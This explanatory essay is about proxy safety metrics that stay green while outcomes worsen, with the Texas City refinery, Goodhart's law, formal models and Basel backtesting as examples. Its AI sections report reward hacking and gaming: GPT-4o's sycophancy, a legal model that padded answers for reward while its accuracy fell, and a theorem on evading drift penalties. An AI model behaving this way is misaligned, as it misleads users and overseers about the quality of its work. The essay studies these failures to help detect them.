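# Safety metrics and real outcomes under distribution shift: how proxies fail and how the failure is measured

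## What is a proxy metric, and what is a false green?

A safety metric is a number people use to judge whether something is safe, such as the injury rate at a factory or the share of dangerous requests that an AI model refuses. It is usually a proxy, which means it stands in for an outcome that people care about but that is slower, rarer or harder to see, such as a fatal explosion or harm to the model's users. A proxy is useful as long as it moves together with that outcome. People establish this link under particular conditions, and it may fail when those conditions change. The metric can then still look fine while the real situation gets worse.

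On March 23, 2005, an explosion during the start-up of a processing unit at BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. BP had judged the site's safety mainly by its rate of personal injuries. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) says that the site's managers reported a "best ever" injury rate to a visiting BP executive in July 2004. Six days before the explosion, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might again be the best ever. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that, shortly before the explosion, contract workers had returned to their trailers from a lunch in honor of their injury record.

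Other figures had been getting worse for years. Loss-of-containment incidents, in which a plant lets out material that should stay inside pipes and tanks, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In 2004 a burst pipe caused a $30 million fire, and three workers died in two other accidents. The refinery's safety plan, dated eight days before the explosion, included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. BP's executives had considered intervening, but one of them told the investigators that they held back because the injury rate had improved.

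Injury rates mostly count frequent, minor accidents such as falls. The explosion resulted from deferred repairs, thin staffing and faulty instruments, all of which can get worse while a site gets better at preventing falls.

### The terms

The *outcome* is what people ultimately care about, here whether anyone is killed at the refinery. The *proxy*, or proxy metric, is a quantity they monitor because the outcome is hard to observe directly. A reading is *green* if it is in the acceptable range. A *false green* is a case in which the metric is green but the outcome is bad, as at Texas City in March 2005. Statisticians would call this a miss, or type 2 error.

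A *mismatch* is a state in which the metric and the outcome no longer agree as they did when somebody validated the metric by comparing the two and finding that they moved together. This is different from a false green. Even a sound metric will sometimes produce a false green, because no proxy is perfect, and a mismatch can last a long time without producing any if people are lucky. In the five years before the 2005 explosion at Texas City, operators ran the liquid in the tower at the center of the accident above the range of its level gauge in more than three quarters of start-ups, with no comparable disaster.

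A *checker* is a second mechanism that watches for mismatch between the metric and the outcome. BP's count of leaks could have served as one, but according to the Safety Board, BP tracked the count without managing it. In August 2004, the process safety manager at BP's Texas City refinery also showed plant managers that the site accounted for over 90 percent of that year's process safety losses across BP's refineries. BP seems to have had no rule tying such a warning to a decision.

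Texas City fits the definition of mismatch a little awkwardly, because the injury rate probably never tracked the risk of explosions. After accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, Britain's safety regulator had already told the company that personal injury figures are not a reliable measure of that risk. So part of the problem was that managers treated a reasonable proxy for everyday injuries as a proxy for explosion risk.

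### Why anyone relies on a proxy

Some outcomes, such as refinery explosions, are too rare to manage safety by. The process safety manager at Texas City said in the same presentation that serious incidents were easy to ignore because they were so infrequent. Other outcomes arrive late. A trial of a cancer drug may need years to show whether patients live longer, while a scan shows much sooner whether a tumor has shrunk. In medicine, such a stand-in is called a surrogate endpoint. Some outcomes are expensive to observe. To learn what a chatbot's advice did to the people who took it, a company would have to follow up with each of them, whereas a click on a thumbs-up button costs almost nothing to record. And when the outcome is a death, waiting to observe it defeats the purpose of a safety metric.

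A proxy for rare events is hard to validate. If explosions are too rare to guide safety decisions, it will also take a long time to observe enough of them to tell whether a low injury rate goes with fewer explosions.

Dropping a bad proxy therefore usually means adopting a better one. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cited industry guidance that recommends tracking both near-misses and signs that the safety system is working, such as whether inspections happen on time. These measures are closer to the causes of an explosion than an injury rate is, but they are still proxies and can also fail. At Texas City, staff ticked off critical start-up steps they had not carried out.

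### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

The best-known statement of how proxies fail comes from monetary policy. In *Problems of Monetary Management*, Goodhart (1984) wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." The essay examined Britain's troubled attempt to run a new system of monetary control after 1971. It dates back to a July 1975 conference in Sydney, and the Reserve Bank of Australia lists it as the first to refer to what became Goodhart's law.

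Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had in mind a specific regularity that he had helped to estimate. In 1970 the Bank's research found that the amount of money in the economy had a stable relation to incomes and interest rates. If that relation held, the authorities could steer the money supply through interest rates alone, which became one of the arguments for abolishing direct limits on bank lending in 1971. Within about two years the relation had broken down, with broad money, the measure that includes most bank deposits, growing far faster than it implied.

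Critics blamed the breakdown on lax policy. Goodhart attributed much of it to the new rules, which had made banks compete so hard for deposits that some customers could profit by borrowing money and depositing it again. A narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen as its main guide, kept its old relation. Goodhart noticed a similar pattern abroad, where the measure each central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator was almost always the one that broke down worst. He stated the law itself as a joke in a footnote.

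The same measure later failed in the opposite direction, reading red when the outcome, at least for inflation, was good. Margaret Thatcher's government made broad money its official target, and in the summer of 1980 the end of another set of banking controls raised broad money by nearly 5 percent in a single month. It kept growing fast in the early 1980s, while inflation fell at roughly the pace the government wanted.

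Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote this in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), about the spread of audits in British universities. She was following Hoskin's *The 'awful idea of accountability'* (1996), which had already presented the law as a general one about measures and targets. Later authors have divided it into four variants, according to how the failure occurs.

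Campbell's law is about as old. In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell wrote about how governments evaluate social programs. He argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his examples, a school program in Texarkana paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on it. In another, Soviet nail factories made the largest nails when their production quota was by weight and the smallest when it was by number, whatever sizes people needed.

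Goodhart's law describes how an indicator stops being informative when it becomes a target. The second half of Campbell's law also covers harm to the outcome, which gets worse because people shift effort from the work to the number. For example, a factory that makes only large nails to meet a quota is worse at supplying nails than it was before the quota.

### Distribution shift

Campbell thought that achievement tests may well be valuable "under conditions of normal teaching aimed at general competence." The validity of any proxy likewise depends on the conditions in which people use it. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions in which people validated a metric and those in which they use it.

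Statisticians usually distinguish three kinds of distribution shift. Here *x* stands for the inputs, which can be observed at the time, and *y* for the outcome. P(*x*) is how often each kind of input occurs, P(*y*) is how often each outcome occurs, and P(*y*|*x*) is the chance of an outcome given the inputs. For example, a hospital might estimate each new patient's risk of pneumonia from age, temperature and cough.

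- Covariate shift: the inputs change, while P(*y*|*x*) stays the same. A retirement home opens nearby and the patients get older, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms is as likely to have pneumonia as before.
- Label shift: the frequency of the outcome, P(*y*), changes, while people with a given outcome look the same as ever. A hard winter brings many more cases of pneumonia, with the usual symptoms.
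- Concept shift: the relation between inputs and outcome, P(*y*|*x*), changes. A new strain causes pneumonia without fever, so a normal temperature is no longer reassuring.

These shifts cause different problems. Covariate shift is harmless if the hospital's estimates were already right for old people, though the hospital may have seen too few of them to know. Under label shift, a green reading can become less trustworthy even if the estimates work on sick and healthy patients exactly as before. If the method misses one case in ten, it wrongly reassures 2 people when 20 of 1,000 patients are sick, and 20 people when 200 are sick. Concept shift is perhaps the worst, because the estimates go wrong on patients who look familiar.

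Real changes usually combine these types of shift. A new strain in a hard winter would bring all three at once. How a change is classified also depends on which inputs are considered. A metric reduces a situation to one number and omits most of it. When something it omits changes, the relation between metric and outcome will seem to have changed to a person watching only the metric. For example, the injury rate at Texas City left out the condition of the equipment. As repairs fell behind, the same injury rate came with a higher risk of explosion.

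### Pressure on the metric and change in the world

Proxies fail for two broad reasons. The first is that someone optimizes the metric, as in Texarkana, where the contractors wanted high scores and found a way to get them that involved little learning. The second is that conditions change, even though nobody is optimizing the metric. In the pneumonia example, a virus mutates and a rule that used to work stops working. Climate researchers face this second danger when they use the width of tree rings as a proxy for past temperatures, because the rings will stop tracking temperature if rainfall or disease comes to govern the trees' growth.

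The remedy depends on why the proxy failed. If people were optimizing the number, one obvious remedy is to stop rewarding them for it, though that has its own drawbacks. The Texas City refinery had a target for completing its process safety tasks on time, and the completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The refinery's process safety manager linked the fall to a 2003 decision to remove the measure from the bonus formula. Removing the reward doesn't help when the proxy failed because the world changed, since there was no pressure on the number to remove, and somebody has to compare the proxy with the outcome again.

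The two causes often occur together because optimization itself moves a system into new conditions. People validate a metric on the behavior that exists at the time. Pressure to score well then favors whatever behavior scores best, including behavior that was rare or absent during validation, such as teaching the answers to a test. Nobody has checked whether a good score means a good outcome for that behavior. Goodhart's case also involved both causes, because the authorities relied on a regularity they had observed under lending limits and abolished those limits in order to use it.

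A recent example from AI involves both causes. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two kinds of test. Before release, the company runs the model on sets of test questions, which it describes as a proxy for how useful the model is to its users. It also gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with those of other users. The results of both kinds of test looked good, but neither was set up to detect sycophancy.

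The update optimized the model partly for user approval by adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The trial with users relied partly on the same clicks. Because training had already favored answers that users approved of, their approval in the trial was weak evidence that the answers were good for them.

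OpenAI was also seeing more people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than it had even a year earlier, and an over-agreeable answer can do more harm there than in response to a question about code. OpenAI does not estimate how much each cause contributed, and it may not be possible to do so. Before the release, a few of its expert testers had noticed that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concern against the good metrics and decided to release the model.

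## How can a metric stay green while the outcome gets worse?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides Goodhart's law into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once, but each starts from a different kind of change.

### The four variants

Regressional Goodhart is the form of Goodhart's law with the fewest preconditions. No proxy matches its outcome exactly, so picking the highest scorers selects partly for a good outcome and partly for error in the scorers' favor. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Taller players may be better on average, but the tallest person in the country is probably not the best player. This can happen without any change in the world, because the selection itself creates a covariate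 shift. The team now looks only at very tall people, while the chance that someone of a given height plays well stays the same.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when the pursuit of high scores leads into a range where nobody has compared the metric with the outcome. Sometimes the metric fails there because it relies on an oversimplified rule, as when a straight line fits a gentle curve well over the ordinary range but badly outside it. In other cases, the relation between the metric and the outcome actually changes past some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for, so the reading stays moderate while the damage grows. A covariate shift into unfamiliar conditions triggers the failure, but it will look like a concept shift to someone who watches only the gauge. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between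 regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate.

In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the system and causes a concept shift, a change in the relation between metric and outcome. For example, an energy company might choose a site for windmills using an accurate model of local wind speeds. If it builds enough of them, they slow the wind and the model becomes inaccurate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models trained against a learned scoring model, describes a case in AI. Informative answers may tend to be both longer and better, so the scoring model learns to reward length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

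Adversarial Goodhart involves people or other agents with their own goals. In the standard example, possibly a legend, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people started breeding cobras. In a subtler version, the agents learn the metric in advance and favor options that benefit them when the metric's error is large. Large errors are common among the high scorers, so the agents benefit when a regulator picks those. This is also a concept shift, and it tends to begin when people find out that the metric matters.

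### The metric as outcome plus error

The simplest formal model of a proxy is M = G + E, where M is the metric, G the outcome and E the error, and where high values of G are good. Suppose that G and E are independent and follow normal distributions with mean zero. The best estimate of the outcome behind a reading of *m* is then

E[G | M = *m*] = *m* · var(G) / (var(G) + var(E)).

The fraction is the share of the metric's variation that comes from the outcome. (The E before the brackets means "expected value", not the error.) With var(G) = 1 and var(E) = 0.25, the fraction is 0.8, so the expected outcome for a reading of 2 is 1.6. If var(E) rises to 4, the fraction falls to 0.2 and the expected outcome for the same reading falls to 0.4.

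*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows the variances of the outcome and the error can discount each reading by the right amount. That discount becomes wrong if conditions change and people keep using it. If the variance of the error rises from 0.25 to 4, the chance that a reading of 2 comes with a below-average outcome rises from about 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 3. This particular change shows up in the metric, because the spread of the readings doubles.

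Other changes don't affect the metric. Suppose the mean of G falls by 1 and the mean of E rises by 1. In a school, for example, pupils might learn less while exam coaching raises their scores enough to offset the loss. The two changes cancel in the sum, so M has the same distribution as before, but the average outcome at every reading is lower by 1. With var(E) = 0.25, the average outcome at a reading of 2 falls from 1.6 to 0.6. If green means a reading above zero and a bad outcome is one below zero, half of all readings are green both before and after the change. The share of green readings with a bad outcome rises from about 15 percent to about 68 percent.

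No statistical test on the readings can detect this, however many readings there are. Other kinds of data can help, but not always. Zuo and Wang (2026) show in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* that a shift in a hidden cause of the outcome and a shift in its proxy can have the same effect on all the observable data.

### When errors have heavy tails

When the error is normally distributed, a higher reading always implies a better outcome, though the outcome improves by less than the reading does. Whether this still holds under strong selection for high readings depends on how often the error takes extreme values. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value falls off more slowly than any exponential curve, as is common with incomes and financial returns. A normal distribution has a light tail.

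As a crude example, suppose the outcome is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the metric is accurate except that one case in 1,000 triggers a bug that adds 10 points. Among cases that score above 2, about 96 percent have outcomes that are really above 2. Among cases that score above 5, the bugs outnumber the genuine high scorers by more than 3,000 to 1, because outcomes above 5 are so rare. The average outcome in this second group is no better than in the whole population, so selecting only the very highest scorers achieves nothing, even though selecting moderately high scorers works well.

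*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result. As the threshold for selection rises, the expected outcome of the selected cases returns to the population average. The proof assumes that the outcome and the error are independent, that the outcome has a finite mean, and that the outcome's tail is lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. It also assumes that the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than having a heavy tail, which means that when the sum of two such errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is. If the error's tail is instead light enough, and the outcome has no upper limit, the expected outcome rises without limit.

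A metric can correlate strongly with the outcome overall and still mislead people who select only the top scorers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, examine whether the metric and the outcome still correlate within that group. If the error follows a power law and the outcome is bounded, a metric with an overall correlation of 0.9 can mislead anyone who selects less than roughly the top half. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. With normal errors, their formula allows far narrower selection, and at a correlation of 0.99 some useful correlation remains down to roughly the top one in 50 billion.

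El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "strong" when the correlation between metric and outcome becomes negative among top scorers, so that harder selection makes the outcome worse. In their simulation with power-law errors, the expected outcome rises at first, falls sharply and then settles at the level random choice would give. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a set of proofs that preceded Kwa and colleagues' paper, shows that selection on the metric can never do worse on average than random choice if the error is independent of the outcome. For any given error, a higher threshold for the metric means a higher threshold for the outcome, which can't lower the average outcome.

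The argument therefore depends heavily on independence, which is the assumption critics attack most. They usually object that a proxy works in the situations people had in mind when they chose it and fails in others, so its error is nothing like random noise. The wind gauge's error, for example, is near zero in a breeze and large in a hurricane. Kwa and colleagues themselves say that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice.

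El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the metric's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the outcome, yet selecting ever harder on the metric makes the expected outcome infinitely bad. This happens because the error has its heaviest tail where the outcome is worst, so the most extreme readings come mostly from disastrous outcomes.

Attempts to weaken the assumption slightly have also failed. Suppose that the outcome is normal with variance 1, and that the metric has an error variance of 4 for cases within 1 of the average but is perfectly accurate for all others. This metric is unbiased and strictly more accurate than one that is equally noisy everywhere. But its highest readings come almost entirely from middling cases with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues, who devised the example, put the limit of the expected outcome at 0 as the selection threshold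 rises. The limit is actually 1, because the better middling cases are more likely to exceed a high threshold. Their point still holds, since the expected outcome would have grown without limit if the noise had been equal everywhere.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the outcome and the error are independent and work out two cases. In the first, the two are jointly normal with covariance *c*, and the fraction in the formula above becomes (var(G) + *c*) / (var(G) + var(E) + 2*c*). They assume that the outcome varies more than the error, which keeps the fraction positive, and conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about variance. With var(G) = 1, var(E) = 4 and *c* = −1.5, so that errors tend to be large when outcomes are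 poor, the fraction is −0.25. A reading of 2 then implies an outcome of −0.5, and higher readings imply worse outcomes, even though both tails are light. In the second case, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the outcome is poor, and selecting on the metric drives the outcome to its minimum.

To test whether the errors of real metrics are heavy-tailed, Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. Under their theory, optimization should be safe if errors are light-tailed and independent of the answers' quality. Yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had found that training too hard against small reward models makes answers worse by the standard the reward models were meant to approximate. Kwa and colleagues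 think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on the answers' quality, although the reward models in that study may have had heavier tails.

Their main theorem concerns the common safeguard of penalizing a model for drifting from its original behavior. Developers measure this drift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the old and new versions give to the same outputs. The theorem shows that if the reward has a heavy tail, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no measured drift. It behaves as before nearly all the time and very occasionally produces an output with an enormous, mistaken reward. A developer would then see two green metrics, high reward and low drift, even though the model is no more useful than it was before training.

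El-Mhamdi and Hoang suspect that heavy tails are most likely where a system changes its own surroundings. In their small simulation, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever it has already recommended. The metric matched the true goal except that it underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the two had a correlation of 0.8, which many people would consider good. Yet the algorithm with the highest metric score scored 986 on the true goal, while the best algorithm scored 56,539. They offer this as a suggestive example, not as evidence about real recommender systems.

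### What the metric leaves out

Additive error describes some failures poorly. The injury rate at Texas City may have measured injuries accurately, but it omitted the state of the equipment. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this kind of omission. In the model, people want more of several features of the world, but resources are limited. These people give an AI system a goal that includes only some of the features.

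One of their examples is a site that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If none can fall below zero, and the site starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, the total starts at 16. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers tell the system to maximize revenue plus engagement, which is the proxy. If the system raises both together and takes evenly from the other two, the total climbs to 20 when all four reach 5, and the proxy rises from 2 to 10. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls. The proxy peaks at about 14, when diversity and well-being are at zero, so the total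 is also about 14, less than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization converges, every feature the proxy omits ends at its lowest possible value. While any of an omitted feature remains, the system can trade a little of it for a little more of something the proxy counts. The model assumes that increasing a feature always uses up resources, so features almost inevitably come into conflict eventually. In reality, some changes improve several features at once. Replacing a corroded pipe at a refinery, for example, can prevent both leaks and injuries. The result is most plausible once people have already made the easy improvements of this kind.

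An omitted feature at its minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also look for conditions under which optimization is sure to make the outcome arbitrarily bad. They use a mathematical property called compactness, which roughly means that nobody can keep moving in any direction forever without running out of resources or dropping below a given level of value. If this property holds and an omitted feature can fall low enough, optimizing the proxy eventually pushes total value below any chosen level.

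In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the harm depends on how low the omitted features can go. In Neth's example, a world's value is the sum of its happiness and beauty, and resources allow about 3.3 of each, or about 4.25 of one and none of the other. Maximizing happiness alone lowers the total from 6 to 4.25 if the world starts with 3 of each, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if it starts with 2 of each, even though beauty vanishes in both cases. The condition is too strong because it rules out any scale of value with a worst possible level, and proxies can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

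Neth proposes two replacements. "Minimal Balance" holds if the best achievable states all contain more than the minimum of some omitted feature, so maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best state. "Actual Balance" holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today and any state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today, so maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. Neth's example is an academic department that maximizes its number of publications. The department may gain by accepting slightly less significant papers, but if significance falls to nothing, no number of papers will make up for it.

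Actual Balance is close to the conclusion it supports, so it doesn't prove much by itself. I think it is useful in practice because someone can apply it to a real metric by asking whether things would be worse than they are now if everything the metric omits were as bad as possible. For a refinery judged by its injury rate, the answer is clearly yes. Neither Neth nor Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can say how soon the decline would begin, because their results concern the long run and assume nothing about the path there.

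Neth also notes that a proxy may cover every feature and still be wrong about how they combine. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can be just as bad. In its simplest example, an AI system controls two switches at a railway junction. The humans value the outcome at 0.9 if both trains go straight, 0.7 or 0.4 if one turns, depending on which, and 0 if both turn, because they crash. The system's values match the humans' except that it values the crash at 1. A sufficiently powerful optimizer with those values will cause the crash.

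More generally, Cross and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many states and the humans regard none as perfect, a single wrong value can make such a catastrophe possible. With 20 switches there are over a million states, so a test could find that the system agrees with the humans on more than 99.9999 percent of them despite the error. Even a very high average rate of agreement therefore guarantees little about a system that searches for the state it values most. This is a worst case, and the theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce that one error.

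### Why a gain can turn into a loss

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains geometrically why optimizing a proxy often helps at first and hurts later. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The paper represents each possible behavior as a point whose coordinates record how often the system takes each action in each situation. These points fill a solid with flat faces. A reward corresponds to a direction, and a behavior earns more the farther it lies in that direction.

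The true reward and the proxy point in somewhat different directions. A walker who wants to get as far north as possible, for example, might follow a compass that points northeast. Every step takes the walker farther north, so the compass seems to work. Then the walker reaches a long wall that runs from west-northwest to east-southeast. The only way to keep making progress toward the northeast is to follow the wall east-southeast, which takes the walker farther south with every step. The compass is no more wrong than before, but the wall blocks every direction that would make progress both north and northeast.

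Optimization behaves in much the same way. If the angle between the directions of the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, improving the proxy at first also improves the true reward. The path has to turn at each face of the solid, and after any turn the true reward may start to fall. The risk grows with the angle between the rewards and with the amount of optimization.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial worlds, such as grids and random networks of states, with randomly drawn rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of experiments. This figure depends on how they drew the worlds and rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems, but it suggests that the reversal is common enough to matter, though not universal. They also derived a rule for stopping early, which requires knowing how far apart the proxy and true rewards can be. Stopping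 early avoids the decline but gives up some gains that would have been safe.

People rarely know how far apart the metric and the outcome are. Neth discusses a simpler rule, which is to stop when things start getting worse, but in a false green the metric gives no sign of that. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the point at which the proxy starts to fail in advance without a mathematical description of the gap between the proxy and what people want. It concludes that developers of general-purpose AI need a firm limit on optimization. The paper also considers it plausible that strong optimization does harm by default, but this claim rests largely on judgment, because the theorems establish only that it can do harm, under conditions nobody has verified for general-purpose AI.

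### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately set up a failure of this kind. They trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open language model, on yes-or-no legal questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal reasoning problems. The reward depended on an answer's length and its number of citations and legal terms, but not on whether it was correct. They also recorded a "Confidence Theater Score" from 0 to 1, which was not used in training. It was designed to show when a model was getting better at sounding like a lawyer, whether or not its answers were right.

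They measured accuracy on 84 held-out questions at three points in the first tenth of training.

| Training step | Proxy reward | Accuracy | Confidence Theater Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 0.500 | 0.890 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.440 | 0.916 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.333 | 0.937 |

The number of correct answers fell from 42 to 28 while the reward rose. With so few questions, some of the fall could be chance, but a larger test after training, on 320 other questions, leaves little doubt that accuracy got worse. It fell from 0.500 to 0.072. Over all of training, the smoothed reward climbed from about −0.5 to 1.7, so a developer who watched only the reward would have seen improvement.

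The share of responses that contained a properly formatted answer fell from 90 percent to 11 percent, but the model had not necessarily become worse at law. An accuracy of 0.500 on yes-or-no questions is what guessing would give, so it had little skill to lose. Sahoo and Shenk had told the model to put its answer at the end and had cut off every response at 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The reward kept increasing with length beyond that limit, so the responses grew until there was no room for an answer. The model may also have learned to avoid giving a definite answer, but this experiment can't separate the two explanations. It used one model and a single training run, so the exact numbers may not hold for other models or runs.

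The Confidence Theater Score rose along with the reward, from 0.84 before training to 0.98 after it on the larger set of questions. It was meant to rise as responses became more lawyerly, and it did. But it combined the same three features as the reward, so any training that raised this reward would have raised the score, even if accuracy had risen too. In practice, the score mostly tracked length, the feature that training changed most. By the end, nearly every response scored close to 0.99, so the score could no longer be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

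Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be "structurally independent" of the proxy it monitors. In the additive model, a checker is C = G + F, where F is the checker's own error. In the shift that was invisible in the metric, G fell by 1 and E rose by 1. If F stays the same, C falls by 1 while M doesn't move, and the gap between them reveals the problem. If F rises along with E, the checker stays green too. So keeping the checker out of the training, as Sahoo and Shenk did, isn't enough, because whatever inflates the proxy must also leave F unchanged.

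BP's count of leaks at Texas City came fairly close to meeting this requirement. Preventing falls does little to stop pipes from leaking, so the count could rise while the injury rate improved.

Even an independent check can be useless if it hardly responds to the outcome. Sahoo and Shenk also tested whether the citations in the model's responses had a plausible form, regardless of how many there were. All 12 case names they extracted from the trained model's responses to the 84 questions passed, including *Boxx v. Long*, which appeared five times and which they suspect the model had memorized as a pattern. The check would have accepted almost any pair of names. Their "Regret Gap", which compares the growth in reward with the growth in correct answers, did rise as the two diverged, but calculating it required the right answer to every question.

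## How are false greens counted, and what does a clean record show?

Once people know how a set of past cases turned out, they can count false greens in a four-cell table. Suppose a plant compares its safety metric with the outcomes of 1,000 past periods, 100 of which went badly.

| | Outcome bad | Outcome good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric green | 40 | 855 | 895 |
| Metric not green | 60 | 45 | 105 |
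| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The *false-green rate*, P(green | bad), is the share of bad periods in which the metric was green, here 40 out of 100, or 40 percent. The *false omission rate*, P(bad | green), is the share of green periods that were bad, here 40 out of 895, or 4.5 percent. Both rates count the same 40 periods, but a plant that wants to reassure people will probably quote the second because it is lower. Someone choosing between two metrics mostly needs the false-green rate, which describes the metric itself. A manager looking at a green reading needs the false omission rate, which also depends on how common bad periods are.

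Overall accuracy is nearly useless here, because the metric is right in 915 of the 1,000 periods and a lamp that always showed green would be right in 900.

The top row is often the hardest to fill in because people investigate alarms more than they investigate good news. If the plant investigated every period without a green reading but only a tenth of the green ones, it would find about 64 bad periods, 4 of them green, and put its false-green rate at about 6 percent.

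We can now add a checker and, for simplicity, count each false green as a mismatch. The checker raises an alarm on 30 of the 40 false greens, so its *mismatch detection rate* is 75 percent. Its *false alarm rate* is 5 percent, which means it also raises an alarm on about 43 of the 855 sound greens. Of the roughly 822 greens without an alarm, 10 are bad periods, so the false omission rate falls to 1.2 percent. However, the false alarms outnumber the 30 true ones, even though the false alarm rate is low.

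The 75 percent has to come from periods in which the metric was green. A checker that catches 70 of all 100 bad periods has a similar overall rate, but it might catch all 60 that the metric already flags and only 10 of the 40 that the metric misses. The false omission rate would then be 3.6 percent.

Suppose next that a label shift makes 300 periods bad instead of 100, and nothing else changes. The metric is still green in 40 percent of bad periods and 95 percent of good ones, which gives 120 false greens and 665 sound ones. The false-green rate is unchanged, but 15.3 percent of green readings now come from bad periods. Adding the checker lowers this to 4.5 percent, the same as the metric alone before the shift. A plant that kept quoting its old false omission rate would understate the current one by a factor of more than three, even if its original validation was flawless.

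### The Basel test for bank risk models

Bank regulators publish the error rates of one of their tests. A large bank estimates each day how much it could lose on its trading positions. At the 99 percent level, the loss should exceed this estimate, called value at risk (VaR), on only 1 day in 100. A day when it does is an *exception*. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced a test based on these exceptions in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996).

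Supervisors count a bank's exceptions over about 250 trading days, roughly a year. An accurate model produces 2.5 on average. Up to four exceptions put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber zone (originally yellow), and ten or more in the red zone. The exception count is the proxy, and the outcome is whether the model is as accurate as it should be. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* lists how often chance alone would lead to the wrong conclusion. In this table, "coverage" means the share of days when the loss stays within VaR.

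| Exceptions needed to fail | Accurate models (99% coverage) that fail | Models with 98% coverage that pass | Models with 97% coverage that pass | Models with 95% coverage that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 45.7% | 12.2% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| 5 or more | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.0% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

The green zone corresponds to the second row. A model with twice the allowed rate of exceptions gets a green result 43.9 percent of the time, and one with three times the allowed rate gets a green result 12.8 percent of the time. An accurate model misses the green zone 10.8 percent of the time. If trading results follow a normal distribution, an accurate VaR is nearly 25 percent larger than the VaR from a model with three times the allowed rate, which covers only 97 percent of days.

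The table also shows why the Basel Committee rejected a single threshold. Any single threshold would either fail too many accurate models or pass too many inaccurate ones. The amber zone is for results that an accurate or an inaccurate model could plausibly produce. In the 1996 version, a bank in this zone generally had to hold more capital unless it could show that its model was sound. The multiplier that turns VaR into required capital rose from 3 in the green zone to 3.4 at five exceptions and 4 at ten.

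Using three zones makes the response more proportionate, but it doesn't make a green result more informative. According to the guidance, a green result carries only a small chance of accepting an inaccurate model. That is accurate if the model has 95 percent coverage, but hardly so if it has 98 percent.

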